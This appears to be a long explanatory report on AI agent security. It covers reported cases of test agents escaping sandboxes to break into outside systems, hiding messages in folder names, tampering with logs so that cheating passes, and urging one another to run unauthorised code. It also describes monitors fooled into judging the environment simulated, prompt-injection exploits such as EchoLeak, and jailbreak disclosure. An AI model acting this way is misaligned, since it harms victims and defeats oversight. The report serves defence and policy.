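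The first search also missed a case. Anthropic had used AI agents to look through its transcripts, and they overlooked a set in which Claude could reach the internet. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but using one model to judge another can fail. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the PyPI attack because they concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

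In September Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it had described the three cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had discounted signs that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Early notice is still useful, because a victim can change its passwords without knowing why a model misbehaved. But the first notice should probably describe only what happened and leave the causes for later.

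METR has since agreed to investigate all four cases. It has an initial eight weeks, wide access to transcripts, and permission to hear confidential information from staff, which is much more than the researchers had at OpenAI.

Google and Meta reported similar escapes over the summer. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), many researchers at the AI companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands. Nobody has counted them, just as nobody officially counted the machines the 1988 worm infected.

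### Ten practices in five stages

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which advises companies that train and test agents. *Key Practices* calls them "super intelligence" agents, using the US government's current term for all kinds of AI. The table compares its ten practices with what OpenAI did that summer.

| Stage | Practices | OpenAI's response |
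|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Had yet to define which agent behaviour staff must escalate |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and secure the monitors | Its tool raised alerts, but agents obtained credentials for it |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the activity | Preserved evidence on 5 July, but had left the test running after the June alert |
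| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Restarted on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on the 8th |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Inform the public | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on the 21st |

Practice 7, verifying containment, would have made the most difference, because it would have meant looking for other ways out before restarting. OpenAI repaired only the hole it knew about and restarted, and the agents found another within a day.

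The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight an operator has imposed. The limits can be implicit, and the incident doesn't have to harm anyone outside the company. Anthropic's cases therefore seem to qualify, even though Anthropic's instructions never listed which systems were off limits.

A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. For example, on 8 May, 73 days before OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the program that agents later used to escape. The OECD, which tracks AI incidents worldwide, defines an incident as an event in which harm occurred, so a failed attempt would not qualify.

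A footnote counts prompt injection as an instruction, so the resignation letter would be an ordinary security incident. The distinction is sensible because a company needs to block the attacker in one case and retrain or restrain its own model in the other. But the two can look identical at the start of an investigation. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment, investigators can't classify the incident until they know what the agent had read beforehand.

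Agents can also influence one another. In July an OpenAI agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message resembles a prompt injection, but no attacker wrote it, so the event would still count as a control incident.

All ten practices are voluntary. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes them as meant especially for models that a company has not yet released or runs with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices may also suit organisations that deploy agents, but someone running OpenClaw at home would find little in them to use.

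Some of the advice also conflicts with how the industry works. The agencies warn companies not to rely only on AI to watch other AI. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that leading developers do almost exactly that, because their tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. This might have helped on 27 June, when the decision fell to whoever was on call.

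### Help for the victims

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is largely fair. Most of the ten practices cover how a developer manages its own systems. Practice 8 covers affected parties, and under practice 2, developers should set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But a victim can use that channel only if it knows which developer to contact. Hugging Face did not know until four days after its announcement, and two of Anthropic's victims did not know they were victims.

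Hugging Face also wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands because they could not distinguish responders from attackers. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. A small firm might not have the hardware or staff to do this. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a suitable model ready before an incident, and developers could help by giving known response teams access that the safeguards do not block.

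The victim's first tasks are much the same when a criminal controls the agent. In its *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026), published in September, NSA warned that attackers using AI were targeting badly configured and unpatched networks more often and on a larger scale. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA, after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, had also issued guidance, urging organisations to tighten access controls and arrange authorisation in advance. OpenAI's experience, in which 956 secrets were lost in less than six hours, suggests why advance authorisation matters, since a responder who has to find a manager before disconnecting a system may lose hours.

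### What a report must contain

A response team can do little with a report that an agent "did something strange". Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked agent needs. An older AI system might go wrong in a single exchange, so its owner could report the input and the output. An agent takes many steps, and the attack may enter at any of them. The report therefore has to reconstruct the whole path:

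- what the agent was for, what it had permission to do and how much freedom it had
- which tools, data and outside services it could use, and in which versions
- what it read from its memory and wrote to it
- which other agents it exchanged messages with or delegated work to
- what it did at each step, from its logs and tool records

Suppose an attacker plants a false bank account number in a purchasing agent's memory in January, and the agent pays an invoice into that account in August. The August records show the agent using its memory normally, and only the January record shows who put the number there.

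The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues object that the act does not specify records of tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and that six months may run out before anyone recognises a gradually prepared attack. In the invented example, a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the January record by the time the money left. In Anthropic's fourth case, the break-in took place in January and the company found it in August, so a six-month limit could have erased the evidence. That case was a control incident, not an attack on an agent, but it shows the same problem of late discovery.

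Keeping everything for longer is risky because the logs may contain personal data, trade secrets and working passwords, and the experts warned that attackers could target the reporting system itself. The logs may also be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating pass, so a company should store its records where the agent cannot change them. Pustozerova and colleagues' list is expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested whether reports that follow it lead to better repairs. The researchers also acknowledge that there are few documented attacks on agents in real use, since most attackers still find stolen passwords and deceptive e-mails cheaper.

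### Who has to report

European and Californian law already require some AI developers to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* cites Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. A code of practice adds detail for developers that sign it. Article 73 covers AI systems used for purposes the act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025.

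| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
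| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, usually to national authorities | Usually 15 days | August 2026, but most high-risk requirements wait until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |

These rules may not all cover the Hugging Face break-in. The code of practice comes closest, because it names cybersecurity breaches. Article 55 applies to models on the European market, but an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 also took part. SB 53 mostly concerns incidents that kill or injure people or cause a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way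 about whether that provision covers agents that hid messages in folder names.

The deadlines also start only when a company knows about an incident. Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, has proposed giving developers 24 hours to notify the government after discovering one. That rule would help other companies prepare, but it would not have exposed Anthropic's January break-in any sooner. To expose such incidents sooner, a law would have to require companies to monitor their tests or search their records.

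Under all four rules, the report goes to a public authority, not to the company that the agent attacked. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law that makes AI companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents then did. He had already asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million of computing power for defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Publishing everything could hurt other victims, though. Anthropic initially held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into. Requiring AI companies to give each victim the records that concern it would meet much of Delangue's demand without that danger.

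### Is there a CERT for agents?

CERT/CC connected the sites involved in an attack, and FIRST connected the response teams. No organisation yet appears to do both jobs for control incidents, though several do part of this work.

National response teams already pass on warnings. On 21 July, Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, published *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), based on what Hugging Face had disclosed about the break-in. Such teams can also help the owner of a hijacked agent or the victim of a criminal's agent, but they cannot see what happens in an AI company's tests.

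AI developers share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. NIST's slides from a May workshop that covered this arrangement, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separate the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to a government. Hugging Face had a different need in July, for someone to ask every major developer whether the attack might be theirs.

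METR and Redwood Research investigate incidents when developers invite them. Johnson reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on such small organisations and should use established response firms. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, one such firm. Tracing an intruder and explaining why a model decided to break in take different skills, so investigations seem to need both. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Cyber Safety Review Board did similar work on ordinary break-ins until 2025.

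Besides the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, and METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results. These records preserve what people have learned and help researchers find patterns, but they don't provide anyone to call during a break-in.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would be closer to a CERT. Led by the Department of Homeland Security, it would circulate warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Banking and other industries have had such centres for decades. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed trusted systems for sharing incident reports among the things to build. The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for the paper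 ranked these systems second in importance, and ranked response playbooks third for value for money. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during that company's exercises. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations, but does not name sharing incident reports as one of them.

A centre that circulated warnings and also kept a contact at each major developer could have asked all of them on 16 July to check their records for the stolen logins. Warnings alone would have done little for Hugging Face. This should be easier to organise than CERT/CC's work in 1988, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, whereas the internet then had 60,000 hosts. The developers' lawyers may still object, because the companies compete, an admission could bring a lawsuit, and the US law that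 protects the sharing of attack details depends on short renewals. Even if every developer took part, the centre could not trace an agent running on downloaded weights, because no developer would have its logs.

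## Can flaws in AI agents be reported and fixed like software flaws?

Flaws in ordinary software can often be fixed before criminals use them, through a private report, an embargo, a CVE number and a patch. The same procedure has already worked for several AI agents, because much of an agent is ordinary software.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching an employee's e-mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months working out how it worked. In January 2025 they found that an outsider could make it leak confidential data by sending a single e-mail. The e-mail contained hidden instructions for Copilot to put the data into the web address of an image. When the employee's program tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

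Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft that month. Microsoft attempted a repair in April but found more problems in May, as Goldman reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full repair to the same month. On 11 June, Microsoft disclosed the flaw publicly as CVE-2025-32711, and Aim published its research.

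Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft knew of no attacks using the flaw. It had fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published the notice only for transparency, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very slow for such a repair. It took that long partly because the flaw was so new that finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining it to them took time.

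Microsoft responded to EchoLeak by changing the software around the model. Copilot already had a filter to catch injected instructions, another to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which images could load, but EchoLeak got past all three. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping certain links and images from incoming messages, and reportedly let customers limit Copilot's use of outside e-mail. These changes made it harder for an attacker's text to reach the model or for data to leave, but the model could still follow instructions in the text it read. Gruss thinks preventing that would require redesigning how agents are built.

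Researchers have therefore kept finding new ways to make Copilot leak data. The dates in the table come from *Trust No AI* (2024), Reddy and Gujral, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

| Flaw in a Copilot assistant | Found or reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Data hidden in a link | February 2024 | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 |
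| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Date not published | By June 2026 |

EchoLeak sent data out through a Microsoft Teams service on Copilot's approved list, and SearchLeak did much the same through Bing. In August 2026 Microsoft patched another leak, which researchers had found partly by questioning Copilot itself, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Each fix closed a specific leak but left the model's underlying weakness in place.

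### Which flaws get a CVE number

Other agents have CVE entries too. In August 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot that let an attacker run code on a programmer's machine (stack.watch, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2025). CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact "total". In 2026 Capsule Security found that outsiders could use public web forms to extract company data from agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Salesforce's Agentforce. Both companies issued patches, and the Copilot Studio flaw became CVE-2026-21520, but the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) warns that the risk remains.

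In June 2025, Gruss publicly warned that Agentforce might have a weakness like EchoLeak. Agentforce evidently had such a weakness ten months later, despite the warning.

Whether a flaw gets a number depends partly on whether the vendor regards it as a flaw. The security company Tenable found that a file's name could carry a prompt injection into GitHub Copilot Chat. GitHub insisted that Tenable report it through a bounty website that Tenable could not use, and four weeks passed before Tenable noticed that the project's own files directed reports to Microsoft. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor then declined to issue a fix, on the grounds that users should rely on a setting that marks a project as trusted.

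In October 2025 the CVE program's AI working group presented a draft guide to when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the same argument, on the grounds that a CVE is supposed to help people find and repair one specific weakness, whereas adversarial prompts work against models in general. NVIDIA compares such prompts to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies in the website that passes it untrusted text. It allows one possible exception, for a model that somebody has deliberately corrupted during training, because that file is dangerous and users can replace it.

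NVIDIA is probably right to attach CVE numbers to applications, since application makers are the ones who can close a leak. But the comparison with SQL injection makes their job sound easier than it is, because agents have no equally dependable defence. Some models are also weaker than others, and a buyer would want to know about the differences NIST found even if they don't belong in a CVE entry.

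CVE entries give little information about AI. The catalogue of weakness types that accompanies CVE has a separate category for prompt injection (CIRCL, *CWE-1427*), but Microsoft filed both SearchLeak and the Copilot Studio flaw under the older, broader category of command injection (for the Copilot Studio flaw, see MITRE, *CVE-2026-21520*). For *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to pick out the AI flaws disclosed since 2021.

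### Why model flaws fit badly

A version of a program either has a traditional software flaw or doesn't. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the distinction is less clear for models. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get messages past the filter is valuable. Between those extremes, someone has to decide how many failures amount to a flaw.

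It is also hard to tell which version of an AI model has a flaw, because most people use models that run on a developer's computers and can't see when the developer changes one. Once the developer fixes a flaw, outsiders can no longer reproduce it or check what was wrong. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the entry for EchoLeak, has only a dash where the affected version should be.

One flaw may also affect several developers' models. Ruth Appel, a Stanford researcher, calls such flaws "transferable", because models trained on similar data or built in similar ways can share them. A CVE entry for one company's product gives other companies no particular reason to check theirs. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, researchers do not yet know how to tell whether an agent's flaw will generalise.

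### What "fixed" means for a model

Suppose a researcher reports a text that makes an agent leak data in 2 of every 100 attempts. If the developer's staff try it 20 times, there is a 67% chance that they see no leak. They could then honestly close the report because they could not reproduce the problem.

Now suppose they do confirm it. They could train the model further, which halves the success rate, or leave the model alone and block the route by which the data leaves. The agent then faces 1,000 attempts. For simplicity, the attempts are independent.

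| | No repair | Extra training | Route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds in hijacking the agent | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Expected hijackings | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one hijacking | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Expected leaks by the reported route | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The training is worthwhile because it prevents ten leaks. But an attacker who needs only one success is still almost certain to get it, so calling the flaw fixed would be misleading. Blocking the route fixes the reported leak, although the model obeys the attacker as often as before. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak mostly worked this way. An attacker who finds another route can start again, as the later Copilot flaws showed.

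A developer would find it very hard to reduce the hijacking success rate enough to call the model itself fixed. To keep the chance of even one hijacking in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the rate to about 1 in 20,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 attempts with no successes. Even a drop from 2% to 1% is easy to miss, since a tester would need roughly 2,300 attempts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

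These figures also apply only to the text that the researcher reported, and a reworded version may succeed more often. EchoLeak's e-mail passed Microsoft's filter partly because it read like a normal request to a human colleague. A developer that announces a fix to a model's behaviour should therefore say which attacks it tried, how many times, and how often they succeeded before and after the change. It can reasonably call a flaw "fixed" without those details if it has blocked the route that the attack used.

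### Who accepts reports about models

Most bounty programmes were built for ordinary software flaws. In its November 2025 CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) says it aims to acknowledge security reports within three working days. The policy excludes problems with a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks, and directs them to other channels. Users jailbreak a model to get it to do something its developer has forbidden, whereas prompt injection usually makes an agent act against its own user.

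A prompt injection that steals data would probably still qualify as a security flaw under OpenAI's policy, but OpenAI generally does not assign CVE numbers to flaws it fixes on its own servers. If EchoLeak had been in a hosted OpenAI product, it might never have appeared on the public CVE list.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, compared what the large developers offered for jailbreaks in August 2026. Both have a stake in better reporting, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers.

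| Developer | Where an outsider can report a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; participants must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | A similar bounty for those weapons; also an open, unpaid channel for jailbreaks that help with hacking, with no confidentiality agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Excluded from its flaw-reporting programme; users can flag individual answers |
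| Meta | Excluded |
| SpaceXAI | Excluded from its bounty; reports go to an e-mail address |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used SpaceXAI's address to report a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of dangerous request. His evidence included instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automatic reply.

The bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic get reports to people who can act on them, but Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Neither company's agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". OpenAI and Anthropic also each judge severity by their own unpublished criteria, and each has a reason to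 play down a serious finding.

Anthropic's open channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks is much closer to coordinated disclosure. Researchers may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to its model Fable 5 over a jailbreak. If they are right, other developers may not follow until they face similar pressure.

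The law does little to fill the gap. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires flaws such as EchoLeak to be reported only if they cause serious harm.

### Protecting the people who report

Researchers also face legal risks. Trying to get harmful answers from a model can break a developer's terms of use, and the promises that protect people who report ordinary flaws may not cover jailbreaks. The Knight First Amendment Institute says that independent evaluation of AI lacks legal protection, so flaws go unreported. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a developer can still sue a researcher or close their account.

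In March 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and more than 30 other researchers proposed a remedy modelled on software security. Longpre described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Some people e-mailed a developer and heard nothing more, while others posted their discoveries on social media. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises what the group wanted:

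- a standard report form, with rules for researchers on avoiding harm and protecting privacy
- a promise from developers not to sue or ban people who follow those rules
- a coordination centre that passes each flaw to every developer it may affect and tracks what they do about it

Legal protection looks like the cheapest of these, since a developer can offer it by changing its terms of service. The coordination centre would do more to address flaws that several models share, but it would need funding, and developers would have to cooperate.

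Cattell and colleagues had proposed something closer to CVE a year earlier. They use "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits, so their list would include bias as well as security problems. Developers would publish that purpose and those limits in detail. Automated tests would check whether a report was reproducible, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The panel is attractive because a vendor would no longer have the last word, as it did over Tenable's report. But a developer could still avoid many reports by describing its model's purpose narrowly. Cattell and colleagues try to prevent this by letting the scope grow to include common uses the developer did not plan for.

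CERT/CC already has some experience with AI. In 2019 it published a note about a way to fool Cylance's malware detector, which used machine learning. That flaw never received a CVE number. Another company's e-mail filter did get one, for a weakness that let outsiders copy its model. The practical remedy was to make the product reveal less information alongside its decisions, rather than to change the model.

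In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI directly into CERT/CC's process. The project is young, and developers can still ignore the reports. Developers may even have a legal reason to ignore them, since a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse that also grades each jailbreak, notifies every affected developer at once and publishes how long repairs take.

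### Does a deadline make sense without a full repair?

Disclosure deadlines, such as CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's 90, pressure vendors to finish a patch. They suit the software around a model fairly well. If the vendor hosts the agent, the deadline doesn't need to include extra weeks for customers to install the patch.

EchoLeak shows that such a deadline would still be uncomfortable. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, so 90 days would have run out between 1 April and 1 May. Microsoft released its first repair in April, but it proved incomplete in May. Under a strict deadline, the flaw might have become public just when Microsoft believed it had fixed it. Aim instead waited for a full repair, and no attacks are known to have happened in the meantime. But waiting put users of other agents at greater risk, because the makers of those agents could not check for a weakness they had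 not heard of.

There are strong reasons to publish flaws in AI agents without waiting for models to stop obeying injected text, which might never happen. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so attackers had plenty of examples to work from. Customers who know about a leak can also stop the agent from reading outside e-mail.

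The case for withholding is strongest for the exact wording of an attack, because anyone can paste a paragraph into an e-mail, while using a traditional exploit often takes some skill. Jailbreaks that extract help with weapons are more dangerous to publish, because the likely victims can't protect themselves by restricting an account or applying a workaround. Google has argued that these problems need long-term work and do not suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. If so, a private report with a deadline would still be useful.

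The best rule is probably to set a deadline for work that a developer can finish. Within 90 days, the public would learn which product was affected, what an attacker could do, and how often the attack succeeded before and after the repair. The text of the working attack would stay private for longer, as CERT/CC kept exploits private when it adopted its 45-day rule. For weapons jailbreaks, researchers could tell governments and all affected developers at once, and publish only that the problem existed and how long each developer took to respond. Withholding details would reduce the danger, but skilled attackers might still reconstruct some attacks from a general description.

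Models with published weights remain the hardest case. Even during an embargo, the developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded, so a published jailbreak will work on those copies for as long as anyone keeps them.

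## Can an AI agent be contained as firewalls contained a network?

Nobody can yet patch a language model so that it never follows instructions in text from strangers. But an agent's owner can limit what the agent can reach, much as organisations put firewalls around machines they could not repair.

Firewalls mostly kept outsiders away from the machines inside a network. A barrier around an agent must also contain a program that may try to escape, because an attacker has hijacked it or because it is pursuing its task recklessly. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in how their systems are set up.

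### Five barriers

An isolated machine, or sandbox, lets a program use only the files and connections its owner allows. Owners combine it with four other barriers, and each of the five resembles something from the firewall era.

| Barrier | Firewall-era relative | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | AT&T's outer machine, which held nothing secret | Misuse of whatever the owner lets inside |
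| List of permitted addresses | Packet filter | Who receives the data at a permitted address |
| Monitored gateway | Relay or proxy that kept a log | Whether the user wanted a message sent |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | One-time passwords, and an inner machine offering only three services | Misuse that stays within the permission |
| Human approval | Proxy that could refuse single commands | What a command will do once it runs |

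The three agencies recommend single-use machines, which an owner can discard after a task along with anything an attacker has planted there. But a sandbox protects only what stays outside it, and an e-mail assistant needs the mailbox inside the sandbox. Many owners may not use a sandbox at all. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that users of OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, have to switch the sandbox on themselves.

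Restricting an agent to a list of permitted addresses fails when an attacker can use one of them. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes how researchers made Anthropic's office assistant, Claude Cowork, upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The list allowed this because it included Anthropic's address. Salesforce's list included an expired web domain, which researchers registered and used to collect leaked data.

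A gateway can examine individual requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, because a new address can carry stolen data to an attacker. The forum also suggests granting a permission only when a task needs it and revoking it right afterwards. This suits a single purchase better than a job the agent does every morning, such as updating a calendar from the inbox.

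### Why a packet filter cannot simply be copied

A packet filter could detect a forged login from the address in the packet's header. A harmful instruction to an agent has no such mark, because it is ordinary language in an e-mail the agent is supposed to open or on a website it is allowed to visit.

A harmful e-mail that got through a packet filter needed a particular flaw in the mail program to do damage, whereas any sentence an AI agent reads might work as an instruction. Blocking every instruction from a stranger would not help much, because users often want an agent to act on what a stranger has written, for example by paying an invoice.

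A filter for agents has to judge what a text means. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 14 different wordings would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Willison's newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (2025) reports that researchers who made determined attacks on 12 published defences got past most of them over 90% of the time.

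### Three conditions and a Rule of Two

The alternative is to design the agent so that obeying a harmful instruction does little damage. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, encounters untrusted content, and can send information out. If the owner removes any one condition, the theft fails even when the model obeys the attacker.

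Willison usually prefers to block the agent's means of sending data out, since this reduces its usefulness the least. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode, and OpenAI's head of security said it was not meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful.

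The three conditions cover only stolen data, but a hijacked agent could also delete files or make a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third condition to include changing anything, as well as communicating externally. An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
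- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The limit applies to each session because text the agent has read stays in its prompt until a new session starts.

Willison liked the rule but later updated his post *New prompt injection papers* to object that an agent that processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C) can do harm even without private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older security principles and acknowledges that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The rule was written for prompt injection, so it offers only incidental protection against control incidents.

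### A travel agent with one permission removed

One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant. Such an agent might read hotel websites, have access to the traveller's passport and card numbers, and be able to send e-mails and make bookings. If a fraudulent hotel's page told booking agents to e-mail the guest's passport number to a "verification desk", an agent with all three permissions might do so.

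**Without untrusted content**, the agent reads only listings that a few trusted partners have checked. The instruction never reaches the model, but the agent can't search the rest of the web for the traveller, so it misses many honest small hotels. The partners also have to check everything on their sites, including guest reviews, because strangers write them.

**Without private data**, the agent searches the whole web but has no passport number, card or account, so it can't send the passport number even if it follows the page's instructions. The traveller has to make the booking, and the page could still lead the agent to recommend the fraudulent hotel.

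**Without a way out**, the agent can read the page and has the passport number, but it cannot send or book anything by itself. It prepares a booking for the traveller to confirm. Meta's solution is close to this, and it also stops the agent from opening web addresses it has constructed. The traveller loses very little convenience but becomes the last check, and someone who confirms without reading could still pay a deposit to the fraudulent hotel.

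A developer could also split the job, so that one session searches the web without access to private data and another makes the booking without reading the web. If the first session passes a paragraph of text to the second, that text can include the harmful instruction. Passing only a hotel's number from a fixed catalogue would be much safer.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a similar separation within a single task. It develops a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

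1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the e-mail. It writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the e-mail.
3. A second model reads the e-mail and returns an address. This model has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted because it came from the e-mail.
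5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against the user's rules. It can send to a known address immediately, but may have to ask the user about an unknown one.

An instruction in the e-mail to forward the whole inbox may fool the second model, but the program has no step that forwards anything. The e-mail could instead trick that model into returning the attacker's address. Willison's original design would then have sent the reminder to that address, but CaMeL's label and rule can stop it.

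Other systems, such as Microsoft's FIDES, work on the same principle. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes it as never letting the agent make decisions based on untrusted data. This is the closest agents have come to separating commands from data, which is how websites are protected against SQL injection.

### What the protection costs

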